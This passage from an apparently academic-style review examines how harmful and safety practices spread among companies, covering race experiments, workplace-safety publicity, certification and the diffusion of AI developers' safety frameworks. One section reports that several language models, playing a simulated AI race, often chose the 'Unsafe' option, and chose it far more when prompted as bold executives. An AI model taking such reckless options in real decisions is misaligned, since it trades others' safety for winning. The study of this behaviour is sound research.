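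The evidence is weaker still for the claim that gives the paper its title, that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant when the analysis included first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant when it left them out (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The rules also give a trailing player a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Someone who expects to lose faces little risk of a setback and earns 1.4 more points a round by choosing Unsafe. In a real race, a company that is behind can still cause an accident and suffer the consequences.

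The stakes were small. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, and the 100-point prize was worth £2. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they weren't mostly students, but the sums were about what students earn in a laboratory. A game like this can show that some people match a stranger's risky choice when they can see it and a prize depends on it, as formal models of AI races assume, but not how a company makes a decision such as weakening a written safety commitment, which may take months of argument among managers, lawyers and directors.

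The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, yet conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. To support that conclusion, they would need a comparison group that played alone or competed for a smaller prize.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player race with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Humans chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its pattern of choices was different.

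To find out what each player was responding to, Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict the player's next choice from five facts, such as the opponent's last move and who was ahead. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano. The figure of 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading, because that model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the risk level was a common shock that made their choices match without either having to react to the other.

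Pham and colleagues also tested models with instructions that described either a bold executive or a cautious one. Each of these models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often with the bold description. Among humans, a taste for gambling made almost no difference to this choice.

The models may not have understood the race well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. They also ran races of three to five players with the two smallest OpenAI models. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as competitors were added, unlike in emissions testing, but adding players also changed the payoffs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

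## How safety practices spread

Suppose carrier F starts phoning a sample of its customers every evening to ask whether their parcels arrived, and pays for any that didn't. The calls and payments cost F £300,000 a year, and most of the benefit goes to customers. Forged signatures, by contrast, saved the carrier money at its customers' expense. B therefore has no reason to copy F unless, for example, retailers prefer carriers that check or a regulator punishes those that don't. B could also announce the calls and not make them, which would be cheaper.

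### Learning from a neighbour's punishment

Some of the best evidence on how safety practices spread comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, began issuing press releases about sites whose fines exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure how other workplaces reacted. A site fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but its neighbours were more likely to read about the fine in the local paper. OSHA didn't tell the public about the cutoff, so managers had no reason to aim just below it, and Johnson found no sign that fines bunched on one side of it.

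OSHA applied its cutoff for press releases loosely, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. In a 2017 working paper, Johnson therefore scaled up the difference in violations found near sites on either side of the cutoff. When a site's fine was just above the cutoff, inspectors later found an average of 0.45 fewer violations per workplace they visited in the same sector within 5 km. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 0.45/0.26, or 1.7 per workplace, a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 near sites just below the cutoff. The improvement appeared within six months and lasted at least three years. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve, however close they were.

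Johnson also estimates that crossing the cutoff reduced inspections triggered by deaths and other very serious accidents by 0.13 per group of neighbours, or 47% of the average. That estimate must be partly due to chance, because scaling it up in the same way implies that a press release prevented about 0.5 such inspections in groups that averaged fewer than 0.3.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The working paper's figure was at least 40, but it counted only workplaces within 5 km. Johnson's 2022 slides report improvements up to 50 km away, which probably explains most of the difference. Both figures somewhat overstate the advantage of press releases, because they include a release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the site inspected. OSHA also can't issue a release until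 an inspection finds serious violations, and only about 1% of inspections led to fines above the cutoff for a release.

Before 2009, only two of OSHA's regions used a $40,000 cutoff for press releases. Johnson found that violations near sites fined just above $40,000 fell in those two regions but not in the others, so the likely cause is publicity rather than some other change at that threshold.

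The reason publicity worked is less clear. Managers may have feared bad press of their own, or they may have thought OSHA was cracking down. Johnson favours the first explanation, partly because neighbours improved at least as much on rules that the press release hadn't mentioned. A release led to 3.9 fewer violations at each workplace in areas with strong unions, but had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Johnson infers that employers improved where workers had enough bargaining power to use the news against them. However, fear of inspectors could also explain both findings. A manager who fears an inspection may fix problems the release didn't mention, and that fear could be greater where unions are strong, because unions can help workers complain to OSHA.

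Managers at these workplaces seem to have learned the consequences of misconduct from what happened to a neighbour, as managers in the accounting studies did. None of the workplaces was copying a good example.

A data breach can give rivals a similar warning without a regulator. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, studied material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's controls serious enough to let large accounting errors through. After a peer was breached, companies that had not been breached had fewer material weaknesses in later years, including in their IT systems. They were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management. Ashraf controlled for unobserved characteristics of each firm that change over time, but this is still an association. For example, if hackers exploit software that a whole industry uses, every company has a reason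 to fix it, even if it ignores the company that was hit.

Companies and their auditors find and report weaknesses in the companies' controls themselves, so fewer reports could mean better controls or less searching, though it would be odd for a company to search less after a rival's breach. New board appointments are easier to count, but they are weaker evidence of conduct because a company can appoint a specialist without improving its security. *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills*, a thesis on the breaches at the retailer Target and the credit bureau Equifax, reports that other firms changed their preferences for directors with IT skills although their own risks had not changed.

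### Copying a rival's commitments

Firms also respond when a rival commits to socially responsible practices. *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019) compared what a firm's rivals did after its shareholders narrowly passed or narrowly rejected proposals on matters such as greenhouse gas emissions, workforce diversity and the treatment of employees.

According to an earlier working paper by Cao and colleagues, the data covered 1,407 votes between 1997 and 2011. They counted companies as rivals if they described similar products in their annual reports. They measured conduct with ratings from KLD, which credits firms with "strengths" for good practices and marks them down for "concerns". In the year after a proposal narrowly passed, rivals scored 0.16 points higher than rivals did after a narrow defeat, about 38% of a standard deviation. The main estimate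 uses 135 votes, some as far as 16 percentage points from the 50% threshold, so not all were close. Narrower ranges gave similar results.

Two other findings make a common shock less likely. Rivals copied the particular commitment, so a vote on the environment raised their environmental scores but not their scores for diversity or employee relations. Companies of similar size that sold different products showed no significant response. However, KLD's analysts may have looked harder for good practices in an industry once a vote had drawn attention to it, which would raise rivals' ratings even if the rivals did nothing new.

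The improvement came from added strengths, and concerns did not fall significantly. In the environmental category, a company can earn a strength by preventing pollution, but also by publishing a substantial report or signing a set of principles. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and trouble with regulators. Rivals therefore seem to have added initiatives without measurably reducing harm, although a year may be too short for emissions to fall.

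Rivals responded more when the company that held the vote carried out the proposal. Cao and colleagues identified such companies partly by whether their own ratings rose, which is a weak test because an industry-wide trend would raise rivals' ratings too. But the result also held when they searched news reports and company documents for evidence of action. Proposals that passed but were not carried out still had some effect on rivals, so part of the response was to the announcement alone.

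Cao and colleagues explain the copying differently in their working paper and their published article. Over the three days around a vote, rivals' shares returned 0.58 percentage points less if the proposal passed than if it failed, while shares of the voting company's alliance partners returned 1.17 points more. The working paper attributes the rivals' losses mainly to uninformed herding, in which companies imitate others without working out whether it would benefit them. The article describes the copying as a strategic response to a competitive threat, since the losses were larger at companies that would find it harder to catch up. The losses fit both explanations, because investors might expect a rival to waste money on imitation or to lose customers to a company with a better reputation.

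Companies also partly choose whom they follow. *Peer Group Governance* (2026) documents the peer groups that companies in the S&P 1500 share index named between 2005 and 2021, and finds that companies increasingly use them to guide decisions, including on environmental protection. A company that chooses its own peers could pick ones whose standards it already meets.

### Certificates for distant customers

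A firm that takes a safety practice seriously may want to prove it. ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 1996, is a standard for managing a plant's effect on the environment. To earn a certificate, a plant must set environmental targets, make people responsible for them and keep records. An outside auditor must confirm that this management system exists and works. The standard does not limit how much the plant may pollute.

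Most customers cannot see how a supplier runs its plant, particularly from another country. King, Lenox and Terlaak argue that companies use certificates to reassure business partners who lack information about them. On this account, certification spreads along supply chains when buyers prefer certified suppliers, because suppliers without a certificate risk losing orders to competitors that have one.

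Research comparing countries broadly supports this. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2011) report that studies of early adoption, beginning with Corbett and Kirsch (2001), emphasised trade and national institutions. Corbett and Kirsch used rough proxies for the causes, and many developing countries were missing from their data. Prakash and Potoski (2006) improved on this by looking at where a country's exports went. They found that firms were more likely to certify if their country's main export markets had already taken up the standard, while openness to trade in general made little difference.

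*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2024) found that export customers and foreign investors who had embraced the standard encouraged certification only in countries with weak regulation. This makes sense if a certificate substitutes for trust in the local regulator, since a buyer who believes that a supplier's government enforces its pollution laws has less need for one.

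Countries that trade with each other also tend to be neighbours with similar laws and customs, so they might adopt a standard at similar times without influencing one another. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* tested several possible channels against each other for ISO 14001 and ISO 9000, an older quality-management standard. ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners, while ISO 14001 spread mainly between neighbours and culturally similar countries. Trade may therefore have mattered less for ISO 14001 than the supply-chain account suggests. Adopting one standard could also help or hinder adopting the next, a question Delmas and Montiel (2008) raise. A plant that already keeps records for a quality auditor should find a second certificate cheaper to get.

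The evidence on whether certification reduces pollution is mixed. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others did, after allowing for past emissions and compliance records. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a study of about 3,700 facilities, also found that certification improved compliance with regulations.

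The best rival explanation is that plants already about to clean up were more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but no one assigned certificates at random, and other studies disagree with them. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several that found no link between certification and environmental performance, including King, Lenox and Terlaak's, and suggest that heavily polluting plants may certify to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections. Certification could then accompany little improvement or even more pollution. Their later article, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019), studied American makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment, and concluded that encouraging certification might effectively reduce toxic releases at large firms. A single average for all plants would hide such differences.

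### Adopting in name

The American chemical industry tried to improve without outside auditors. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Chemical companies shared an interest in improving the industry's reputation, since people tend to blame all of them for one company's accident.

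A shared interest does not give each company a reason to pay for improvements. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three problems. Companies outside a scheme can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing (free riding). Companies with poor records have the most to gain from joining, because membership hides their records (adverse selection). Members can let their efforts slip if nobody checks (moral hazard).

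*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the study covered 1,500 companies and allowed for plant size and the kinds of chemicals they made. Members were improving, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox blamed the programme's design, because it cost companies little to join and had no way to enforce its rules.

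The slower improvement does not prove that Responsible Care made members worse. Companies that expected to struggle with pollution may have been keener to join, in which case members would have lagged even if the programme had done nothing. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make their progress look slower. In any of these cases, though, a customer who chose a member in the hope of faster improvement would have been disappointed.

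Responsible Care is a standard example of decoupling, or adopting a practice in name only. To show decoupling, researchers need to measure adoption and conduct separately, and to compare the adopters with similar firms that didn't adopt. B has decoupled if it announces the evening calls and never makes them. This differs from adopting a practice that doesn't work, as F has done if it makes its calls and just as many parcels go missing. King and Lenox measured pollution and not whether members followed the programme's codes, so their results could reflect either problem, although the lack of enforcement makes decoupling more likely. An AI developer could decouple by publishing a safety framework and testing its models much as before.

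### What an outside check changes

Suppose retailers who value the evening calls bring a carrier an extra £400,000 a year in profit before the cost of the calls. A carrier that makes the calls spends £300,000 on them and keeps £100,000. One that only announces them keeps the full £400,000 as long as the retailers believe it. If an auditor charges £30,000 a year for a certificate and catches half the carriers that are faking, the gains change as follows.

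| | Carrier makes the calls | Carrier only announces them |
|---|---|---|
| No outside check | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| Auditor catches half of the fakers, who lose the extra profit | £70,000 | £170,000 |
| As above, but a faker who is caught also loses £800,000 in other business | £70,000 | −£230,000 |

With no other penalty for getting caught, faking is profitable unless the auditor catches more than three-quarters of the fakers. If getting caught also costs £800,000, the auditor needs to catch only a quarter. How well an outside audit works therefore depends on the consequences of failing it as well as on the auditor's skill. Potoski and Prakash called ISO 14001's monitoring and sanctions a "weak sword".

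The check also protects honest carriers. If all six carriers claim to make the calls and retailers can't tell which ones do, retailers will eventually stop paying extra for the claim. F would then be spending £300,000 a year for no reward and might give up the calls. If carriers can't easily get a certificate without making the calls, those that make them keep their reward, and competitors have a reason to copy the practice and not only the announcement.

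King reached a similar conclusion from research on industry programmes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they also need clear, impartial evaluation, often by third parties. He adds that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

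The contrast between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 fits this argument but cannot prove it. Companies adopted the Responsible Care codes as part of their trade association membership, while individual plants sought ISO certificates, often with particular customers in mind. Those plants might have cut their pollution more than Responsible Care members even without an auditor. The auditor also checks the plant's management system, not its emissions. The equivalent in the parcel trade would be an auditor who confirms that F makes its calls but never checks how many parcels went missing. Certification can make it harder for firms to lie about what they do, but they may still not do enough.

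### Do harmful practices spread faster?

The literature doesn't show that harmful practices spread faster than safety practices, because researchers have mostly studied the two in different settings, with different measures, and have not compared their speeds. Kedia and colleagues measured the chance that a company starts misreporting, while Johnson measured how many rules a workplace breaks. Johnson also measured the effect of unusually vivid publicity within 5 km, which should be stronger than the effect of an accounting notice somewhere in the same industry.

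Research on directors who sit on more than one company's board comes closest to directly comparing how quickly good and bad practices spread. It linked these directors to the spread of both honest and dishonest accounting, but it measured how often companies manipulated their profits, not how quickly either one spread.

Harmful practices and safety practices spread under different conditions. Misreporting spread after companies saw a peer confess without punishment, and backdating of options spread while it was secret. Safety practices spread where outsiders could see a firm's conduct, or at least a certificate, and penalize the firm for falling short. Competition encouraged both kinds of practice. Garages facing more competitors passed more cars on emissions tests because drivers wanted a pass, while exporters sought certificates because some of their customers wanted them. Competition should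 help a safety practice spread when the people it protects are also the customers and can see what they are getting, but it is more likely to spread the harmful alternative when the harm falls on someone else, as with exhaust fumes.

There is a better case that harmful practices and safety practices differ in how deeply companies adopt them. A company gets the savings from forging signatures only if it really forges them, but it can get much of the benefit of evening calls by announcing them and making none. Companies therefore hide harmful practices that they follow and advertise safety practices that they may not, so a count of known adopters will tend to understate the spread of a harmful practice and overstate the spread of a safety practice.

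## How long imitation takes

A reaction slope describes where firms end up after they have finished responding to one another. If imitation turns a 10-point push into a 20-point rise, the slope is the same whether the carriers take six weeks or sixteen years to get there. The 32-point rise calculated from the Italian experiment has no date attached either. To forecast speed, researchers need the hazard rate, here a firm's monthly chance of adopting. A simple version is

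monthly hazard = a + b × (share of the other firms that have adopted)

Here a is the chance that a firm adopts in a given month for its own reasons, such as a falling price or a good trial. The second term is the extra chance that comes from copying. In that term, b is the amount by which a firm's monthly chance of adopting would rise if all the others had adopted, which is different from the reaction slope. As long as a is above zero, every firm eventually adopts, so in this formula imitation affects only when they adopt.

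### Six carriers, three speeds

Suppose A has just stopped collecting signatures and the other five carriers have not. Ignore F's pharmacies, and let a be 0.02 and b be 0.30. Each of the five sees that one of its five rivals has adopted, a share of 0.2, so its monthly chance of adopting is 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.08. Five carriers with an 8% chance each produce about 0.40 adoptions a month between them, so the average wait for the next one is 1/0.40, or 2.5 months. After that, four carriers remain, each with a chance of 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.14, and the average wait is 1/(4 × 0.14), or 1.8 months. In general, when k carriers have adopted, the average wait is

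1 / [(6 − k)(a + b·k/5)]

This treats each month's chance as spread evenly over the month. Adding up the five waits gives the average time until the last carrier adopts.

| Carriers that have adopted | Months to the next adoption, b = 0.30 | b = 0.05 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
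| Total | 11 | 42 | 114 |

The values of a and b are illustrative and don't come from a study. With these values, the last carrier adopts after about 11 months when copying is strong and after nine and a half years when there is no copying.

Most of that difference comes late. If B follows A after three months, the lag is weak evidence that the industry is copying A. At least one carrier would follow within three months 70% of the time if b is 0.30, but also 26% of the time if b is zero. A lag of exactly three months is only about 1.6 times as likely with copying that strong as with none.

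Even that comparison assumes that the journalist knows a. If the insurer's announcement had raised a to 0.08 and b were zero, the wait for the second carrier would also average 2.5 months. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases from first lags alone, however many they observed. The cases differ only in later adoptions, with the last carrier taking about 29 months on average without copying and 11 with it. Researchers therefore need to observe the last carriers to adopt, or estimate a from the period before anyone adopted, and a small industry has very few such waits.

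### Coal, steel and diesel engines

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how quickly firms in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries took up twelve important innovations, including the shuttle car in coal mines and the continuous wide strip mill in steelworks. According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation. Summing up the evidence later in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield wrote that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to do so.

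These industries were much slower than the imaginary carriers. With *a* at 2% a month and no copying, three of the six carriers would have adopted after about 22 months. For that to take five to ten years, *a* would have to be between 0.4% and 0.75% a month, or lower if there were any copying.

Mansfield's model rests on the same idea as the hazard formula. The proportion of holdouts that adopt in a given period depends on how many firms have already adopted, how profitable the innovation is, and how much it costs to install. Metcalfe reports that profitability and cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in speed between the innovations. That is an impressive fit, but a good fit is easier to get with only twelve cases.

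The model predicts that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off, and Mansfield's data fit that pattern. Metcalfe warns that researchers cannot infer the process behind a diffusion curve from its shape. Rank effects alone can produce the same curve if a few firms would gain a great deal from the technology and most would gain a moderate amount. Mansfield's figures are therefore good evidence of how long diffusion took, but much weaker evidence that copying drove it.

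Ignorance doesn't explain much of the delay. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Those are averages from a later period and other industries, but if rivals need about a year to find out and a decade to adopt, they must spend most of the time deciding, raising money and building.

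Copying a finished product still takes time. Mansfield and co-workers asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. On average, an imitator needed about 70% of the time and about 65% of the money that the innovator had spent to get from research to market. For about half of the products, though, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had. Patents slowed rivals less than many people assume, since 60% of the successful patented products had an imitator within four years.

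Firms also take a long time to complete a switch to a new technology. Mansfield looked at 30 randomly chosen railways that switched from steam to diesel locomotives. More than 70% took over eight years to complete the change, and 10% took more than 14. A study that dates adoption from a railway's first diesel engine therefore doesn't measure when the railway stopped using steam. Railways and other firms that start late tend to complete the change faster, so they can narrow the gap in actual use even when they start long after the leaders.

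### Poison pills and golden parachutes

During a wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s, American corporate boards adopted two practices at different speeds. *Poison pills* let existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if an unwanted bidder builds up a large stake, which makes the takeover ruinously expensive. *Golden parachutes* are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) found that pills spread quickly from board to board through shared directors, while parachutes spread slowly, with companies following others in the same metropolitan area.

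The shape of the two networks explains part of the difference. Directors who sat on several boards linked companies across the country, while companies that follow their neighbours seldom pass a practice beyond their own city. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, illustrate how short the paths between boards were. A flu virus that spread only through monthly board meetings, starting on the board of J.P. Morgan Chase in January 2001, could have reached 80% of the thousand largest American companies by May.

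But the same directors could have carried both practices, so the network can't be the whole explanation. Parachutes may have looked self-serving, because they pay the managers the board is supposed to supervise, and boards may have wanted to see local companies adopt them without trouble first. A board can also cancel a pill fairly easily, whereas a parachute is usually a promise in an executive's contract.

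Sharing a director with one company that already had a pill raised a company's rate of adoption by about 60%, according to Chu and Davis's account of an earlier study by Davis. Ties to three such companies more than doubled the rate, and ties to six, the number with the strongest effect, raised it to about 2.5 times that of a company with none. In the parcel example, A's move raises each rival's hazard by 50% if b is 0.05, and to four times its old level if b is 0.30. So even for a practice known for spreading fast through a network, the effect of one tie was closer to the case where b is 0.05. The comparison is loose, because a company could also copy companies it shared no directors with. Still, the takeover wave was a common shock that gave every large company a reason to want a pill, and probably accounts for much of the speed.

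This channel has since narrowed. In 1994 at least 75 people sat on five or more major American boards; by 2012 only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500. In 2000 a company's directors linked it to an average of 7.1 other companies, and by 2010 the average was 5.0. Chu and Davis conclude that if new practices still spread quickly across American business, they do so by some other route. They tested this by simulating the spread of poison pills on the 2010 network, using estimates of influence from the original study. Because the simulation reused those estimates, it shows the effect of a thinner network but not whether the remaining directors have become more or less persuasive.

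Recent technologies have also spread slowly across regions, as measured by hiring. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani et al., 2025) uses patents, earnings calls and job advertisements to trace where companies hired people to work with new technologies. Hiring began in a few places and took around 50 years to spread fully across the United States, with the most skilled jobs spreading slowest. However, a company can start using a technology long before it hires specialists in every region, so these figures don't show how quickly companies adopted the technologies.

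### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption in 2025 and 2026 range from about a tenth of firms to more than two-thirds, depending on what counts as adoption and which firms researchers ask.

| Source | Firms | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Firm Data on AI* | Nearly 6,000 in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Actively uses AI | 69% |
| US Census Bureau, March 2026 | American firms with 250 or more employees | Uses AI in any business function | 35% |
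| US Census Bureau, April 2026 | American firms of all sizes | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 20% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | S&P 500 companies | Uses AI in production or has integrated it deeply | 21% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | S&P 500 companies | Has integrated AI deeply | 11% |

The highest figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of senior executives. Most of their firms have tried AI, but few have reorganised around it. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, though executives' use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

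Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure the reorganising. They extracted the passages about AI from each company's annual filing to the financial regulator and had a language model score them from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of the company's strategy and operations). The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, but it was 62% among technology companies. They chose these filings because the law forbids materially false statements in them, which should limit exaggeration, though Ju's study suggests some remains.

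Census Bureau figures cited by Yu and colleagues give a rough estimate of the hazard. Until October 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. About 10% did in October 2025, up 4.0 percentage points in a year, after a rise of 2.3 points the year before. The share was therefore about 6% in October 2024 and just under 4% in October 2023. Dividing each year's rise by the share of firms that had not yet adopted AI, then by 12, gives a monthly hazard of about 0.2% in the first year and 0.35% in the second. Both are less than a fifth of the 2% in the parcel example.

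Copying would make the hazard rise as adoption spreads, but so would better and cheaper AI tools, which reached all firms at once. The calculation also subtracts firms that stopped using AI from those that started. The jump from 10% in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026 is weak evidence of speed, because in November 2025 the bureau widened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function.

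Counting adopters also misses growth in use within firms that have already adopted. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for OpenAI, analysed records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text that the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the increase. Longer answers would raise this measure even if nobody used the product more often. Still, the gap in use between a firm that bought the product in early 2025 and a rival that bought it a year later could be much larger than their purchase dates suggest, at least until the rival catches up.

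### What speeds copying

A firm can copy only what it can see. Japanese drink makers could find a rival's new product in any shop and copy it within six months, while outsiders couldn't see backdated stock options at all. Mansfield's figure of about a year for details to leak falls between these extremes. But firms don't always quickly copy what they can see. Steelmakers took a long time to install equipment that their competitors were openly using.

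Low cost matters at least as much. A large investment was one of the factors that slowed diffusion in Mansfield's studies, and rivals were more likely to imitate a new product within four years if imitation was cheap compared with the original development. Mansfield also lists non-financial demands, such as new knowledge, new habits and coordination between several organisations. Suppliers can also delay adoption, as production bottlenecks did with the Boeing 707.

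On this reasoning, a practice should spread faster if it involves stopping something rather than starting something. A carrier can stop collecting signatures by sending its drivers a message, but it needs staff, scripts and a budget before it can phone customers every evening. This is an inference from the causes of delay. Mansfield did not measure it, since none of the innovations he studied consisted of stopping something.

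The evidence on reversibility is mostly theoretical. A firm that can undo a mistake has less to lose by copying early. In Walden and Browne's simulations, firms adopted much more slowly as the loss from a wrong adoption increased. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society should adopt a risky technology gradually, because if everyone adopts at once, they may be unable to abandon it when something goes wrong. The quick rise and fall of hybrid corn in New Mexico fits the pattern, since growers can change seed every season. But a firm considers whether it can reverse its own losses, not its customers' losses. A carrier can quickly go back to requiring signatures, but customers will not recover the parcels that disappeared in the meantime.

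People who connect companies can speed up imitation by passing on details that outsiders cannot see and by vouching for a practice. Directors helped spread poison pills this way, and directors and law firms probably did the same for backdating. Fewer directors now sit on many boards, so employees who change jobs, consultants and common suppliers may matter more, though Chu and Davis did not study them.

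Some of these conditions also speed adoption without imitation. Shared personnel mainly raise b, because they bring news of what another firm has done. Low cost and easy reversal also raise a, since a cheap practice that a firm can easily drop is worth trying even if no rival has adopted it. Such a practice can therefore spread through an industry in a few months with very little copying.

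## Written safety commitments among AI developers

Safety frameworks took 17 months to spread from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to eleven other developers, and seven of the eleven published theirs within the same 15 days. The practice might have spread in a few months, since a large AI company can publish a framework at little expense and its rivals can read it the same day.

Under most frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a *capability threshold*, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model. Some frameworks also require this before further training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced this if-then approach in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

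### Twelve frameworks in 17 months

The dates in the table come from *Silent Revision* (2026), for which Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks. The scores measure how much each framework promises and come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Company | First version | Days after Anthropic | Score for content |
|---|---|---|---|
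| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 90 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 241 | 20% |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 272 | 10% |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 287 | 11% |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 503 | 21% |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 506 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 508 | 18% |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 509 | 18% |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | 510 | 16% |
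| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 511 | 8% |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 517 | 16% |

The frameworks cluster in February because companies had promised to publish them by the summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Sixteen companies made this promise at the previous summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and four more joined them later.

The deadline greatly sped up adoption. Of the nineteen other companies that eventually signed, two published frameworks in the eight months between Anthropic's framework and the Seoul summit, a rough hazard rate of 1.4% a month. Two more published between the summit and the end of January 2025, or about 1.5% a month. The next seven frameworks took 15 days, but at the earlier rate they would have taken over three years. Two adoptions in each period is a tiny sample, but no plausible sampling error could explain that difference. If copying had driven adoption,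 the rate should also have risen gradually as frameworks accumulated, but it hardly changed until the deadline.

The remaining two companies, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind did so four days before, so the approaching summit may have hurried it. OpenAI published 90 days after Anthropic, which looks more like a response, but a single lag between two companies is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI could also have taken the idea directly from METR, or from the British government, which set out in 2023 what such policies should contain.

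Imitation may have worked through governments instead. The Seoul commitments asked companies to do roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the London-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. If the early frameworks served as the template, Anthropic influenced Cohere and NVIDIA even if neither company was watching it. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, the spread began as a mimetic or normative process and became a mildly coercive one.

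The coercion was mild because companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises. Eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six of them, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, and add that DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counts a thirteenth framework, from Shanghai AI Lab. The practice therefore spread to most of the leading American developers but much less widely elsewhere.

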